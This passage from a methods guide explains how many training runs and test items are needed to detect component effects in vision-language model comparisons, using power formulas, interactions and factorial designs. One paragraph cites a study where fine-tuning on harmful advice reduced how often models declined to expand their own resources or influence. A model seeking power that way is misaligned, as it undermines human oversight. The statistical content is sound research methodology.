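Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied Holm's method to a published comparison of nine language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. Nine models form 36 pairs, and the ranking has eight gaps between neighbours. Three of the eight were not significant after the correction:

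| Higher model | Lower model | Gap, in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 8B | 1.3 | 0.065 |
| Llama 3 70B | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 | 0.065 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 0.8 | 0.065 |

Without the correction, all three would have been significant, with p-values of roughly 0.02 to 0.03. Chandrahas had only the published accuracies, not the answers to individual questions, so he had to use an unpaired test. A paired test might have found more of the gaps significant. The analysis also includes only item noise, so it applies to the finished models and not to their training recipes.

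*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison* recommends a single overall test of whether any of the models differ, which also limits false alarms. But a significant result shows only that some of them differ, and researchers still need to correct the individual comparisons to find out which.

No formula can correct for tests that a paper doesn't mention. Suppose researchers train a model with their new encoder five times while fixing small problems, keep the best result, and compare it with one run of the old encoder. If the encoders are equally good and the fixes make no difference, the best of the five runs will on average be 1.16 run-to-run SDs above the mean. That is a false gain of about 0.3 points on POPE, where the SD is about 0.29 points, and 2.3 points on a safety test with an SD of 2 points. Unlike the noise in a fair comparison, this error consistently favours the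 new encoder, so averaging over many papers would not remove it.

### Significant effects are too large

Selection also distorts real effects. If the true effect is one standard error, an estimate must be at least about twice that size to be significant.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call the average overestimate the exaggeration ratio, and they also calculate how often a significant estimate has the wrong sign. For normally distributed estimates, their method gives these values:

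| True effect, in SEs | Power | Exaggeration ratio | Significant estimates with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 4.8 | 9% |
| 1 | 17% | 2.5 | 1% |
| 2 | 52% | 1.4 | Almost none |
| 2.8 | 80% | 1.1 | Almost none |

On a POPE set, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of up to about 0.66 points when retraining variance is included. With that standard error, if a new encoder really improves the score by 0.66 points, 17% of studies will find a significant effect, and these will report an average improvement of about 1.6 points. A reader who sees only these studies will think the improvement is about two and a half times its real size. If another team plans a study around 1.6 points, it will train too few models to reliably detect the real effect.

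For this reason, Gelman and Carlin recommend basing such calculations on outside evidence about plausible effects rather than the study's own estimate. In one of their examples, a survey of 2,972 people suggested that very attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a daughter, but other research on sex ratios made even a 1-point difference seem large. If the true difference were 1 point, then given the survey's standard error of 3.3 points, a significant estimate would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would be eight times too large on average.

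*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these quantities don't help researchers design studies or interpret results, and that researchers should instead test whether an effect exceeds a stated minimum. Such a test would suit component studies well, because an encoder that improves POPE by 0.1 points is of little practical use even if the improvement is real. But published results come mostly from ordinary tests against zero, or from no test at all, and the exaggeration ratio is a useful warning for readers of those results.

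### Real effects that noise hides

The same calculation shows that a study can easily miss a real effect. With a true effect of one SE, 83% of studies find no significant difference, and in 16% of all studies the better encoder scores lower. Correcting for multiple tests makes misses more common. A Bonferroni correction for 20 tests reduces a study's power from 80% at the usual 5% level to about 41%.

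A study can also miss effects because it overestimates the noise. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) tested five changes to a small text model with about 51 million active parameters, including a new optimiser, extra normalisation and an added gate in the attention layers. Sengupta trained 16 of the 32 possible combinations, first with one seed and then with a second. The score was the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts held-out text.

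With one seed, fitting 16 coefficients used all 16 losses and left none for estimating noise. Sengupta first used Lenth's method, which assumes that most effects are zero. It takes the median size of the 15 estimated effects, multiplies it by 1.5 and discards any effect more than 2.5 times as large as the result. The median size of the remaining effects, again multiplied by 1.5, serves as the SE. This gave 0.0102, which implied a run-to-run SD of about 0.020. The repeated runs showed that the SD was about 0.0036, less than a fifth of that. Many of the effects it assumed were zero were real, so Lenth's method had counted them as noise.

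With the first estimate, only three of the five changes had a significant effect. With the second, extra normalisation did too. It reduced the loss by 0.0194 on average, more than the significance margin of 0.0043, which was corrected for 15 tests. Six interactions between pairs of changes also exceeded this margin.

Two seeds per combination were enough here because the loss, averaged over ten million tokens, is an unusually stable score. Extra normalisation improved the loss by more than five run-to-run SDs. On POPE, the typical projector effect of 0.5 points is less than two run-to-run SDs, so a component study would need more runs to detect it.

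Sengupta's results for the gate suggest that an effect can fail to reappear for reasons other than noise. When the gate was the only change to the basic model, it reduced the loss by 0.019, almost four times the SD of a difference between two runs. Averaged over the 16 combinations, it increased the loss by 0.0018, within the margin of error. The benefit in the basic model was probably real but disappeared when other changes were present, although the design can't identify which of them was responsible. Repeating that single comparison with more seeds would only have confirmed the benefit in the basic model.

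## How many training runs and test items does a factorial study need?

Before training anything, researchers can calculate the smallest effect their study could detect. With two runs in each of eight cells, a study could detect a main effect of about half a point if the claim covers only the 3,000 questions of one POPE set. If the claim also covers similar questions about other photographs, the smallest detectable effect is about 1.5 points, and more training runs would barely reduce it.

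### The variance of a main effect

Suppose each component has two choices and the study trains N models, with the same number of runs in every cell. Then N/2 runs use encoder A and N/2 use encoder B. Both halves contain the same mix of projectors and backbones, so their effects cancel when we subtract one half's mean score from the other's. The mean of N/2 independent runs has variance s²/(N/2), or 2s²/N. The main effect is the difference between two such means, so its variance is 4s²/N.

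That is the whole variance if the items never change. But encoder B may help more on some items than on others, so a different set of items would give a different average effect. Let ω² be the variance across items of the encoder's true effect, meaning its effect on each item averaged over unlimited runs. With n items, the full variance is

variance of the main effect = 4s²/N + ω²/n

The standard error (SE) is the square root of this sum, and the minimum detectable effect (MDE) is 2.8 times the SE.

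The formula has no separate terms for answer sampling or the judge because s already includes them. A run's score differs from its cell's average by the training-run deviation, with variance σ_run², plus the average of n item-level deviations, each with variance σ_e². These item-level deviations consist of the run-by-item deviation, answer sampling and random judge error. Therefore

s² = σ_run² + σ_e²/n

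When s is measured by retraining, it already includes the noise from answer sampling, so adding a separate term for that noise counts it twice. The formula does not account for consistent bias in the judge.

Since s depends on n, a value measured on 3,000 questions does not apply to a 300-question test. How much s changes depends on σ_run, and some evidence suggests that σ_run differs between benchmarks. Wang used a paired test over items to compare text models that differed only in their training seed. If retraining changed each answer independently, 5% of the pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level. More than 5% did on the question-answering benchmark NQ, which suggests that some runs were better or worse across the whole test, while fewer than 5% did on the sentence-completion benchmark HellaSwag.

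With N = 2 and one run per encoder, the variance above is 2σ_run² larger than the variance in Miller's formula for two fixed models. In one of his examples, a test needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference (727 with the corrected ω² of 1/12), and he suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. That is enough for a claim about two trained models. But if σ_run is 1 point, a comparison of two runs has an MDE of at least 2.8 × √2 ≈ 4 points for a claim about the encoders, even with a million questions.

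Because the formula does not include the number of cells, 16 runs give the same SE for the encoder's main effect whether the study has four cells with four runs each or eight cells with two. Adding a third component therefore does not reduce the precision of the first two main effects, and the same 16 runs measure all three.

### Runs for one fixed benchmark

If a claim is only about one set of questions, the second term drops out. To detect an effect δ with 80% power, 2.8 × √(4s²/N) must be no larger than δ, so

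N = 4 × 2.8² × s²/δ² ≈ 31.4 s²/δ²

Halving the effect quadruples the number of runs, and so does doubling s. The table applies the formula to three cases and then rounds up so that all eight cells of a 2×2×2 study have the same number of runs:

| s, in points | Effect to detect, in points | Runs from the formula | Runs in eight equal cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 12 | 16 |
| 1 | 1 | 32 | 32 |
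| 3 | 2 | 71 | 72 |

The first row resembles POPE, and the third resembles a small safety test. Training LLaVA-1.5-7B once takes 26 hours on eight A100 processors, so 16 runs take 17 days and 72 runs take 78 days.

These numbers are only as accurate as the estimate of s. SR's runs gave a pooled estimate of 0.29 points for POPE, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.42. Detecting an effect of half a point would take 11 runs if s is 0.29, 7 if it is 0.22, and 23 if it is 0.42. In Liu and Wu's 7-billion-parameter models, the SDs across three seeds ranged from 0.1 to 1.1 points, and those are lower bounds. With an SD of 1.1 points, detecting an effect of 1 point would take 38 runs. A study that must not miss a real effect should plan with a value of s near the top of the plausible range.

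### The correction for few runs

The factor of 2.8 assumes that researchers know s. In practice they estimate s from the same few runs, and that estimate may be too low by chance. Using the t distribution allows for this by raising the threshold an estimated effect must reach to be significant.

In a 2×2×2 study, each cell with r runs contributes r − 1 degrees of freedom, so two runs per cell give eight. To be significant at the 5% level, an estimate must then be 2.31 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96, and 80% power requires a true effect of about 3.2 standard errors instead of 2.8. The required effect falls to about 3.0 standard errors with three runs per cell and 2.9 with four. A 2×2 study with two runs per cell has only four degrees of freedom and requires a true effect of 3.8 standard errors.

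In the first row of the table, 16 runs are still enough, with an MDE of 0.48 points. In the second row, 32 runs give 77% power, so the study strictly needs 40 to reach 80%. In the third row, 72 runs fall just short and 80 are enough.

The formula also assumes that runs are independent, which may be wrong if they share seeds. *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026) compares designs for vision-language-action models, which control robots from images and instructions. The researchers trained most versions once, then trained two similar versions, EffVLA and OFT, with five seeds each. EffVLA succeeded on 79.0% of tasks on average (SD 1.2) and OFT on 77.9% (SD 1.5). If these are ten independent runs, the 1.1-point difference has an SE of 0.86 and is far from significant. Detecting a difference of that size would take about 50 runs.

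But EffVLA led with every seed, by 0.5 to 1.7 points. Seeds that were good for one version were also good for the other, with a correlation of 0.98. The five differences have an SD of 0.46, so their mean has an SE of 0.21 and is clearly significant. A LLaVA study can't count on pairing runs by seed to help as much, because SR's POPE scores varied about as much when the seed was fixed as when it changed.

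### A 2×2×2 study with two runs per cell

Researchers also need a value for ω² to make claims beyond the benchmark. The following two cases use illustrative values, both with N = 16. The first resembles a POPE set, with 3,000 items, s = 0.3 points and ω² = 0.08. The second resembles a small safety test scored by a judge, with 96 items, s = 3 points and ω² = 0.25. These ω² values are for item scores from 0 to 1, so multiplying the square root of ω²/n by 100 converts it to points.

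| | POPE-like test | Small safety test |
|---|---|---|
| SE from runs, √(4s²/N) | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| SE from items, √(ω²/n) | 0.52 | 5.1 |
| Combined SE | 0.54 | 5.3 |
| MDE for similar questions | 1.5 | 15 |
| MDE for these questions only | 0.42 | 4.2 |

The item term accounts for 92% of the variance in both cases. The last row uses the factor 2.8, and using the t distribution instead raises its values to 0.48 and 4.8. The same change hardly affects the row above, because uncertainty in the estimate of s has little influence on that row.

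More runs therefore help only with the narrower claim:

| Runs per cell | Total runs | POPE-like: these questions | POPE-like: similar questions | Safety: these questions | Safety: similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 0.48 | 1.51 | 4.8 | 14.9 |
| 4 | 32 | 0.31 | 1.48 | 3.1 | 14.6 |
| 10 | 80 | 0.19 | 1.46 | 1.9 | 14.4 |
| Unlimited | – | 0 | 1.45 | 0 | 14.3 |

Five times as many training runs reduce the MDE for similar POPE questions from 1.51 to 1.46 points.

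The two terms are equal when N = 4s²/(ω²/n), which is less than 2 in both examples. If s were instead twice the item term's SE, roughly as in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, they would be equal at 16 runs, and a study with fewer runs would gain more from extra runs than from extra items.

### Where does ω² come from?

Nobody seems to have published ω² for a component of a vision-language model, but a small pilot study can estimate it. Suppose two runs of the same cell give different answers to 5% of the questions, and two runs with different encoders give different answers to 13%. Retraining alone accounts for 5 of those 13 percentage points, so the encoder accounts for the other 8, and ω² is about 0.08 if the mean effect is small. Using the full 13% would count the item-level noise from retraining twice, because s already includes it.

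SR's results imply about 5% for POPE, and Wang's rule of thumb, p(1 − p), gives a total of 12% at 86% accuracy, so a value of 0.07 or 0.08 is plausible. But two very different encoders may disagree more. The main effect also averages over projectors and backbones, so if the encoder helps on different questions with each backbone, some of that variation averages out and ω² is smaller than an estimate from one pair of cells.

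The safety example is more pessimistic. At a score of 50%, the rule gives a total of 0.25, and ω² can be that large only if two runs of the same cell almost never disagree. With an s of 3 points on 96 items, they could disagree on up to 17% of the items. At 17%, ω² would be 0.08, and the MDE for similar questions would be 9 points instead of 15.

For clustered questions like POPE's, Miller derives versions of ω² and the answer-sampling variance that fit into the same sample-size formula. If the encoder's effects on questions about the same photograph have a correlation of 0.1, the MDE in the POPE example rises from 1.5 to 1.8 points. Miller recommends sampling whole clusters if the pilot uses only part of a benchmark.

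### Trading runs for items

We can also fix the effect and solve for the number of items. This table uses the POPE values and assumes that s stays at 0.3 however many questions there are, as it would if retraining shifted the whole test:

| Effect to detect, in points | Items with 16 runs | Items with 32 runs | Items with unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 1 | 7,700 | 6,900 | 6,300 |
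| 0.5 | About 200,000 | 39,000 | 25,000 |

One POPE set is more than enough to detect a 2-point effect, and additional runs save no questions. Detecting a half-point effect takes about 160,000 fewer questions with 32 runs than with 16. With 16 runs, run noise alone gives a minimum detectable effect (MDE) of 0.48 points, so item noise has to be very small. With eight runs, no number of questions would be enough to detect a half-point effect.

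If retraining instead changes each answer independently, s shrinks as the test grows, and the studies with few runs need fewer items than the table shows. Either way, the new items should come with new photographs. That is feasible for POPE, because a program can write its questions for any photograph with object labels, but much harder for a safety test with hand-written pairs, like SIUO.

Psychologists face a similar choice between testing more people and giving each person more trials. *Power Contours* reports simulations in which power stays almost constant when researchers exchange one for the other. The simulations assume that the effect has the same direction in everyone and varies more between people when it is larger. For reaction-time experiments, Brysbaert and Stevens recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition, such as 40 participants responding to 40 stimuli.

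Counting observations like this would be misleading in a component study. If 16 models each answer 3,000 questions, there are 24,000 answers per encoder, 15 times that recommendation, yet the MDE for similar questions is still 1.5 points because only the σ_e² term depends on the product of runs and items.

### Interactions need far more runs

The interaction between encoder and backbone compares four means of N/4 runs each, so its variance from runs is

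4 × s²/(N/4) = 16s²/N

An interaction estimate has four times the variance of a main-effect estimate, so its standard error is twice as large. Detecting an interaction of the same size as a main effect therefore takes four times as many runs for the same power, and detecting an interaction half as large takes 16 times as many.

| Effect, with s = 0.3 points | Size, in points | Runs for one fixed benchmark |
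|---|---|---|
| Main effect | 0.5 | 12 |
| Interaction of two components | 0.5 | 46 |
| Interaction of two components | 0.25 | 181 |
| Interaction of all three components | 0.5 | 181 |

The three-way interaction compares eight means of N/8 runs each, so its variance is 64s²/N. In the study with 16 runs, the minimum detectable effect (MDE) for a two-way interaction is 0.96 points on the fixed POPE-like set and 9.6 on the fixed safety test. To generalize from the fixed items to similar questions, researchers add the interaction's variance across items, divided by n. This term is near zero if the encoder helps on the same questions with both backbones, and four times as large as for the main effect if the encoder's effects on each question are unrelated between the two backbones.

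*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) shows that a study with 80% power for a main effect has only 10% power for an interaction half as large. Statistically significant estimates of that interaction would average more than three times its true size.

The factor of 16 depends on the assumption that the interaction is half as large as the main effect. Suppose an encoder's main effect is 2 points. If the encoder adds 2.5 points with one backbone and 1.5 with the other, the interaction is 1 point and the factor is 16. If it adds 3 and 1, the interaction is 2 points and the factor is 4. If it adds 4 and 0, the interaction is as easy to detect as the main effect. One statistician commenting on the post considers the half-size assumption contentious because whether a quantity counts as a main effect or an interaction can depend on how researchers label the choices.

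Some apparent interactions in Yang and colleagues' grid are much larger than the main effects. Raising the resolution of the largest SigLIP2 encoder from 256 to 384 pixels changed the POPE score by +3.9 points with Qwen3, −6.6 with Qwen2.5 and −1.0 with SmolLM2. The average change is −1.2 points, but the changes with the two Qwen backbones differ by 10.5. With single runs, retraining noise gives such a difference an SD of 2s, so noise alone would easily explain it only if s were around 5 points. Two or three more runs of those four cells would probably be enough to tell whether the higher resolution really helps with one backbone and not the other, whereas small interactions need hundreds of runs.

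Many programs code a component's two choices as 0 and 1 by default. In a model with interactions, the coefficient labelled "encoder" is then the encoder's effect with the baseline projector and backbone only. In a 2×2×2 study, this estimate uses a quarter of the runs and has twice the SE of the main effect. Coding the choices as −½ and +½, as the post recommends, gives the average effect. If the claim is about one baseline model, the larger SE is the correct one, and the study needs four times as many runs for the same precision.

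### Components with more than two choices

If a component has k choices, each one gets N/k runs. The difference between two of them has a variance of 2s²/(N/k), so

variance of a pairwise difference = 2k s²/N + ω²/n

where ω² now belongs to that pair. With k = 2 this is the earlier formula. With three encoders, a given comparison needs 1.5 times as many runs in total.

Three encoders also mean three pairwise comparisons. A Bonferroni correction tests each at 1.67% instead of 5%, which raises the factor of 2.8 to 3.2. For a fixed benchmark, the study then needs about 63 s²/δ² runs in total, twice the 31.4 s²/δ² for two encoders. With s = 0.3 and δ = 0.5, that is 23 runs, or 24 in a 3×2×2 study with two runs per cell. Using the t distribution raises the required number further, so three runs per cell would be safer.

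Comparing every pair of eight encoders involves 28 tests, which raises the requirement to about 252 s²/δ², or 91 runs in the same example. Comparing seven new encoders only with an established one involves seven tests and takes 72 runs. Researchers should choose which comparisons to make before they see the scores, because picking the most promising pair afterwards amounts to testing all 28.

The same correction for multiple tests applies when a study examines several components. If researchers test all seven main effects and interactions of a 2×2×2 study, detecting each one takes about 60% more runs than the single-test formula gives.

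### Power by simulation

The formulas assume equal cells, roughly normal scores and plain averages. Real studies may lose a run to a hardware fault or score captions with CHAIR_i, which is a ratio. On a safety test, almost every answer may be safe. In such cases, researchers can simulate the study. MRC CBU's *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, a guide from a brain-research unit in Cambridge, gives the basic method: generate random data many times, fit the planned model each time, and count how often each effect is significant. For a component study, the steps are:

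1. Write down the cells, the runs per cell, the items and their photographs, the number of answers per item and the exact statistical tests.
2. Choose the true main effects and interactions, including the smallest effect worth detecting.
3. Choose the size of each source of noise from a pilot or from published runs: the training-run deviation, item difficulty, the variation in each component's effect across items and photographs, and the run-by-item deviation.
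4. Draw a difficulty and a set of component effects for every item. For a claim about one fixed benchmark, draw these once and reuse them in every simulated study.
5. Draw a deviation for every run and for every combination of run and item.
6. Add everything up for each run and item, convert the sum to a probability between 0 and 1, and draw the answers.
7. If a judge scores the answers, change some labels at random according to its sensitivity and specificity for that cell.
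8. Analyse the simulated scores exactly as planned, and record each effect's estimate and whether it is significant.
9. Repeat steps 4 to 8 about 2,000 times. The share of significant results for each effect is its power.
10. Set the effect of interest to zero and repeat. About 5% of the results should now be significant, and a much higher share means that the analysis is wrong.
11. Change the numbers of runs and items until the power reaches 80%, then check the result with larger values for the noise.

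The number of repetitions in step 9 determines how precisely power is estimated. If the true power is 80%, the estimate has a standard error of 4 percentage points with 100 simulated studies and 0.9 points with 2,000. Fitting a mixed model to 48,000 answers 2,000 times can be slow, so it makes sense to use run averages to find a promising design and the full model only for the final check.

Step 5 can also include runs that fail. Suppose s is usually 0.3 points, but one run in ten scores 3 points too low. The variance is then 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 3² = 0.90, which makes s about 0.95. Detecting half a point would take 113 runs by the formula, instead of 12. The scores are no longer close to normally distributed, so 113 is only a guide. A simulation can show whether an analysis that gives less weight to extreme runs would do better.

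### Which reported effects could such a study detect?

The next table sets the 16-run study beside the effects from published comparisons. All values are in points.

| Component and test | Typical effect | Large effect | MDE, these questions | MDE, similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projector, POPE | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.48 | 1.5 |
| Backbone, POPE | 1 | 3 | 0.48 | 1.5 |
| Encoder, POPE | 2 | 7 | 0.48 | 1.5 |
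| Backbone, safety with images | 1–2 | 7–8 | 4.8 | 9–15 |

The study can just detect a typical projector effect on the 3,000 questions it uses. It would have about 15% power to detect that effect on similar questions, and a significant result would exaggerate the effect by a factor of roughly 2.6. A typical encoder effect appears detectable in both columns, but the published values are probably too large. If a new encoder of similar quality improves POPE by 1 point, the study has 46% power to detect the improvement on similar questions.

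In Yang and colleagues' grid, the MDE depends heavily on the unknown s. Each encoder's mean comes from three runs, and the residual SD for the eight ViT-L encoders was 5.6 points. If we treat all of it as noise, the MDE between two encoders is about 14 points, twice the gap between the best and worst of the eight. If retraining adds only as much noise as in SR's models, the MDE for an average over the three backbones is about 1.2 points on these questions. For conclusions about similar questions, the MDE with the 1,000-item sample cannot fall below 2.5 points however many runs are added, assuming ω² is again 0.08.

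Effects on safety scores are harder to detect. With s = 3, detecting a 1.5-point backbone effect on a fixed test would take 126 runs, or more than four months of training on one eight-processor machine. Sixteen runs could detect a 7-point effect on a fixed test, but with ω² = 0.25, a claim that extends beyond that test's items would need roughly 450 to 650 judged items. An imperfect judge increases the number of runs needed. With a Youden's J of 0.8, the 71 runs in the earlier example become 111.

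These safety figures depend on an assumed value of s, so the first few repeated runs would improve the plan more than any refinement of the formula.

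## How should a study with few training runs be designed and reported?

Researchers who can do only about 16 training runs should usually spend them on a factorial design that repeats at least some cells, and put their remaining effort into adding test items with new photographs. Retraining only the second stage or averaging neighbouring checkpoints takes less compute than repeating a full run, but each leaves some of the run-to-run variation unmeasured.

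Each kind of extra data reduces a different source of noise:

| Extra data | Noise it reduces | Main cost | Where it helps little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Training-run deviation | 26 hours each on eight processors for LLaVA-1.5-7B | Claims about similar questions, if the test is small |
| Items with new photographs | Item-specific component effects | Testing every model on them, and writing them if they are safety items | Claims about one fixed benchmark |
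| Answers per item | Answer sampling | Testing time | Greedy decoding |
| Prompts | Effects that depend on the wording | Testing time | Claims about one fixed prompt |
| Human labels | Judge bias | Annotators' time | Yes/no tests with a checked answer key |

### One swap at a time or every combination?

Suppose a study has 16 runs and the standard deviation between runs, s, is 0.3 points. In a one-at-a-time design, researchers train a baseline and three versions that replace the encoder, the projector or the backbone, with four runs of each. The encoder's effect is the difference between two means of four runs, so its variance is s²/4 + s²/4 = s²/2 and its standard error is 0.21 points. The eight runs with a new projector or backbone are not used in this estimate.

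In a 2×2×2 factorial study, all 16 runs contribute to every main effect, so each effect estimate has a variance of 4s²/16 = s²/4 and an SE of 0.15 points. The one-at-a-time design would need 32 runs to match this. Giving its baseline seven of the 16 runs and the other versions three each barely improves its precision.

One-at-a-time swaps can also mislead when components depend on each other. Suppose a new encoder and a new projector add 2 points together but nothing separately. Adding either one alone to the baseline gives no gain, so both look useless. Removing either one from the finished model loses 2 points, so they seem to be worth 4 points in total. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) used a factorial design for this reason to test four optional parts of a coding-agent adapter.

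Researchers who are studying only the encoder, however, don't need the other cells. Eight runs with each encoder also give an SE of 0.15 points, though the result then applies to only one projector and one backbone.

### Training half of the combinations

A study may want to vary a fourth factor, such as whether the second training stage includes safety examples. Four factors with two choices each make 16 cells. A half-fraction trains only eight of them, for example those with an even number of new choices:

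| Encoder | Projector | Backbone | Second-stage data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Old | Standard |
| New | New | Old | Standard |
| New | Old | New | Standard |
| New | Old | Old | With safety examples |
| Old | New | New | Standard |
| Old | New | Old | With safety examples |
| Old | Old | New | With safety examples |
| New | New | New | With safety examples |

The new encoder appears in four cells, and each projector, backbone and kind of data appears in two of them. The same is true of the old encoder, so the other main effects cancel when the two encoders are compared.

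The study separates the interactions less well. Whenever the encoder and projector are both old or both new, the backbone and data are also both old or both new. The study therefore estimates only the sum of the encoder–projector and backbone–data interactions. If one were +1 point and the other −1, the estimate would be zero. Likewise, the study estimates only the sum of the encoder–backbone and projector–data interactions, and the sum of the encoder–data and projector–backbone interactions.

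Statisticians call effects that a design cannot separate "aliased". According to *Effect Aliasing in Observational Studies* (2024), the art of designing a fraction is to alias effects that seem important with effects that seem negligible. *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015) classifies fractions by their "resolution":

- Resolution III aliases at least one main effect with a two-way interaction.
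- Resolution IV, as in the table, keeps main effects clear of two-way interactions but aliases some two-way interactions with each other.
- Resolution V keeps all main effects and two-way interactions clear of one another.

Even in a resolution IV design, each main effect is aliased with a three-way interaction, which researchers must assume is small.

A half-fraction is a poor choice for a study of just the three components. *Causal Inference for Multiple Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (2019) shows that a half-fraction of three factors aliases every main effect with a two-way interaction. In its four cells, the new encoder appears only when the projector and backbone are both old or both new. If the new projector and backbone add 2 points only when used together, and nothing else has any effect, the estimated encoder effect will be 1 point. Yang and colleagues' grid suggests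 that interactions between encoders and backbones may be too large to ignore.

With 16 runs and four factors, researchers can train all 16 combinations once or a half-fraction of eight combinations twice. The main effects have the same SE either way. The full design separates all the interactions but has no repeated runs for estimating s, while the half-fraction gives eight degrees of freedom for s. If main effects matter most, the half-fraction is usually better. It may omit the combination that looks best. This happened in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators*, which then tested that combination separately.

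Sengupta tested five changes to a text model with a resolution V half-fraction. Its 16 combinations each had one, three or five changes, so the unchanged model needed separate runs. *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (2026) also starts with half of the 32 combinations of five factors, but uses them only to find main effects. It then studies interactions among fewer factors in a second experiment and repeats selected cells with new seeds. This staged approach makes sense when researchers expect most factors to have little effect.

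### New cells or repeated runs?

With the total number of runs fixed, adding cells does not make the main effects less precise, but only repeated cells show how much a score changes when nothing else does. Researchers can repeat just some of the cells. With eight cells and s = 0.3 points, the options for one fixed benchmark are:

| Runs | Repeated cells | SE of a main effect | Degrees of freedom for s | MDE |
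|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | None | 0.21 | 0 | Requires s from elsewhere |
| 12 | Four cells twice | 0.18 | 4 | 0.70 |
| 16 | All cells twice | 0.15 | 8 | 0.48 |
| 24 | All cells three times | 0.12 | 16 | 0.37 |

In the 12-run design, each component choice should appear in two of the four repeated cells. The calculation assumes that s is the same in all cells, so repeating only the old encoder's cells would be risky if the new encoder trains less reliably.

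Partial replication is most efficient in a large grid. Repeating 20 of Yang and colleagues' 210 cells would have increased training compute by less than 10% and provided an estimate of s with 20 degrees of freedom. That estimate would have shown whether the 5.6-point residual SD on POPE was mostly retraining noise or a real mismatch between encoders and backbones.

Researchers should choose which cells to repeat before they see the scores. A surprising score is more likely to come from an unusually good or bad run, so repeating only surprising cells makes the estimate of s too large. Those cells are still worth repeating, but the general estimate of s should not include their repeats.

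Close agreement between a few repeated runs is also weak evidence that seed variance is low. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned text models on medical advice with different shares of harmful answers and repeated three fine-tunes with a second seed. One test measured how often a model declined to expand its own resources or influence. For the reasoning model Qwen3.5-9B, training on entirely harmful advice lowered this rate by 12.1 points with one seed and 12.4 with the other. With 75% harmful advice, the changes were 1.2 and 2.3 points. Pooling these two pairs gives a standard deviation between seeds (s) of 0.57 points, but with only two degrees of freedom, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 3.6 points.

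Kaplan also measured traits from the models' internal activations. Changing the training seed moved some of these measurements by about 20% of the full effect of harmful training, while resampling the test prompts moved them by only 1 to 3%, so error bars based on the prompts alone would have been far too narrow.

### Cheaper ways to repeat a run

A study could train LLaVA-1.5's first stage, which takes 6 of the 26 hours, once per cell and repeat only the second stage. For eight cells with two second-stage runs each, this takes 368 hours instead of 416, or 12% less. But both runs in a cell then share the first stage's random variation, so the differences between them don't reflect it. If the first stage causes a quarter of the run-to-run variance, an SE based on those differences will be 23% too small.

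The second stage may well cause most of the variation. SR retrained only that stage for InternVL2.5 and found about the same spread on POPE as for LLaVA-1.5 with both stages retrained. The models differ in other ways, though, and a 12% saving hardly justifies the uncertainty.

The *Zamba2-VL Technical Report* (2026) compares encoders and backbones by reusing first-stage checkpoints and training them on a smaller dataset than the final models used. A shorter recipe saves more time but can change the component effect being measured. In this report, a gap between backbones on document tests largely closed with the full training pipeline.

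Using the same two seeds in every cell requires no extra training runs and can make comparisons more precise, as it did for the robot models EffVLA and OFT. The analysis then needs a term for the seed, which reduces the degrees of freedom in the 16-run study from eight to seven.

**Averaging neighbouring checkpoints.** Wang compares two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. An unpaired analysis found no meaningful difference. A paired comparison with one answer per problem gave a z-score (the difference divided by its standard error, or SE) of 1.7. Averaging each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5, well above the 1.96 needed for significance. Wang estimates that the SE from sampling problems was a sixth of the SE from sampling answers, which would predict an increase of about this size.

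Averaging the scores of five late checkpoints from each run takes little compute and helps show which of two particular runs is better, but it provides little evidence about whether another pair of runs would give the same result. A run's five checkpoints share the same initial weights and have seen almost the same examples in the same order, so if the run went unusually well, all of them will probably score well. Suppose scores vary between training runs with an SD of 1 point, and the noise in one test also has an SD of 1 point. The difference between two single runs, each tested once, then has an SE of 2 points. Averaging five checkpoints from each run reduces the SE to 1.55 if their test noise is independent, and no number of checkpoints could reduce it below 1.41. Training five separate runs of each model and testing each once would reduce it to 0.89.

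Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured both kinds of variation by training 20 text models with one billion parameters each, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between the final checkpoints of one run also varied more across initial weights (R² = 0.82) and data orders (R² = 0.86). Checkpoints can therefore help researchers identify noisy benchmarks. But two SDs can be highly correlated even if one is always twice the other, so checkpoint noise can't replace s in a power calculation.

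### Getting more from each test

Heineman and colleagues also replaced accuracy with the probability the model gives to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. They measured the signal-to-noise ratio as the gap between the best and worst models divided by the noise between checkpoints. With all 30 text benchmarks averaged into one score, the change raised this ratio from 10.0 to 31.5. The share of training-dataset pairs that small models ranked in the same order as larger models also rose, from 77.0% to 83.7%.

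A component may make a model more confident without changing any of its answers, so a study that scores POPE by answer probabilities should report accuracy as well.

**Pooling benchmarks.** Several weak results can add up to a convincing one. Wang combines the z-scores from different benchmarks as

combined z = Σ w_i z_i / √(Σ w_i²)

where w_i is the weight of benchmark i. Suppose an encoder has z-scores of 1.5, 1.2 and 1.8 on three hallucination tests. With equal weights, the combined score is 4.5/√3 = 2.6, which is significant.

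This formula requires independent errors, but a component study evaluates the same training runs on all three tests. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the correct divisor is √6 and the combined score is only 1.8. A simpler solution is to average each run's benchmark scores and analyse that average like any other score. Researchers should choose the benchmarks and weights in advance and pool only tests of the same ability. An average of POPE and CHAIR could hide the effect of an encoder that improves one score and worsens the other.

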